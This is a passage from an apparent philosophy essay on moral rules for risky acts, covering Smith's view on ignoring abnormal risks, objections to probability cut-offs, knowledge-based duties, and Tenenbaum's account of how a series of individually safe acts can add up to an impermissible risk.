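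Random risks have the opposite problem. Smith ranks lives strictly above headaches, so any chance of death that the agent can't ignore outweighs any number of headaches. If one pill in a billion is poisoned, the agent must leave the friend in pain, yet it may drive to the pharmacy even if the drive is 100 times as likely to kill someone.

Smith accepts this difference. Defenders of standard decision theory often note that people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which suggests that they will accept a small chance of death for $10. In Smith's view, crossing the road doesn't commit them to accepting a lottery with the same odds of death, because being hit by a car would need an explanation and drawing the wrong ticket would not. That fits how many people feel about the two cases, but the distinction matters little to whoever would be killed on the way to the pharmacy.

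Ignoring a risk also removes the agent's reason to reduce it. Barrington describes a clinician who may ignore a risk of killing a patient if it is below 1 in 500,000. A vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of being lethal, and adding a chemical turns it a pretty pink but makes it 100 times as dangerous. Both versions are below the cut-off, so the rule treats them as equally good. Barrington's objection is to probability cut-offs, but it would also apply to Smith's rule if a death from either version were abnormal enough to ignore.

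### Rules based on knowledge

Moral rules could also depend on what the agent knows. Yoaav Isaacs suggested such a view in 2014, though Lee-Stronach notes that Isaacs didn't ultimately endorse it. Under such a rule, a soldier might be allowed to kill only people he knows to be culpable attackers. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so there are none to add up past a limit.

Tenenbaum is sympathetic to this approach but doesn't want the duty itself to mention knowledge. If hosts had to cook a vegetarian meal only when they *knew* that their guest was vegetarian, a host who loved meat could avoid the duty by not asking.

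He also shows that repeated acts cause trouble here. Suppose a soldier knows, each time he fires, that the target is a culpable attacker. If the war is long enough, he still can't know beforehand that he will never make a mistake. The rule therefore permits each shot but forbids going to war, because going to war means killing people without knowing that they are all culpable.

If someone who knows each of 1,000 things thereby knows all of them together, the soldier gets the same answer whether he thinks about each shot or the whole war, but he has to claim to know that he has made no mistakes in 1,000 shootings. If knowledge doesn't combine in this way, his answer depends on which of the two he thinks about.

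Tenenbaum's own solution is to judge a series by the kind of act it amounts to. Shooting at someone with a six-chamber gun that holds four bullets is impermissible, and firing six such guns with one bullet in each is no better. Both endanger the same person, and the risk is about 67% either way. But setting up a system of criminal justice is a different kind of act from holding a trial, so the verdict on a single act with the same total risk doesn't automatically apply to it.

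In another of his examples, a man brings his dog to an office where a colleague, he doesn't know which one, is severely allergic to dogs. The colleague would be in danger only if the lift broke down with the three of them inside. The chance of that is tiny, so the man may take the dog up to his desk. Then he gets a new job operating the lift, and the dog rides with him all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but the total risk is now significant. Tenenbaum thinks taking on a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it would be permissible. On that view, the man may have to leave the dog at home.
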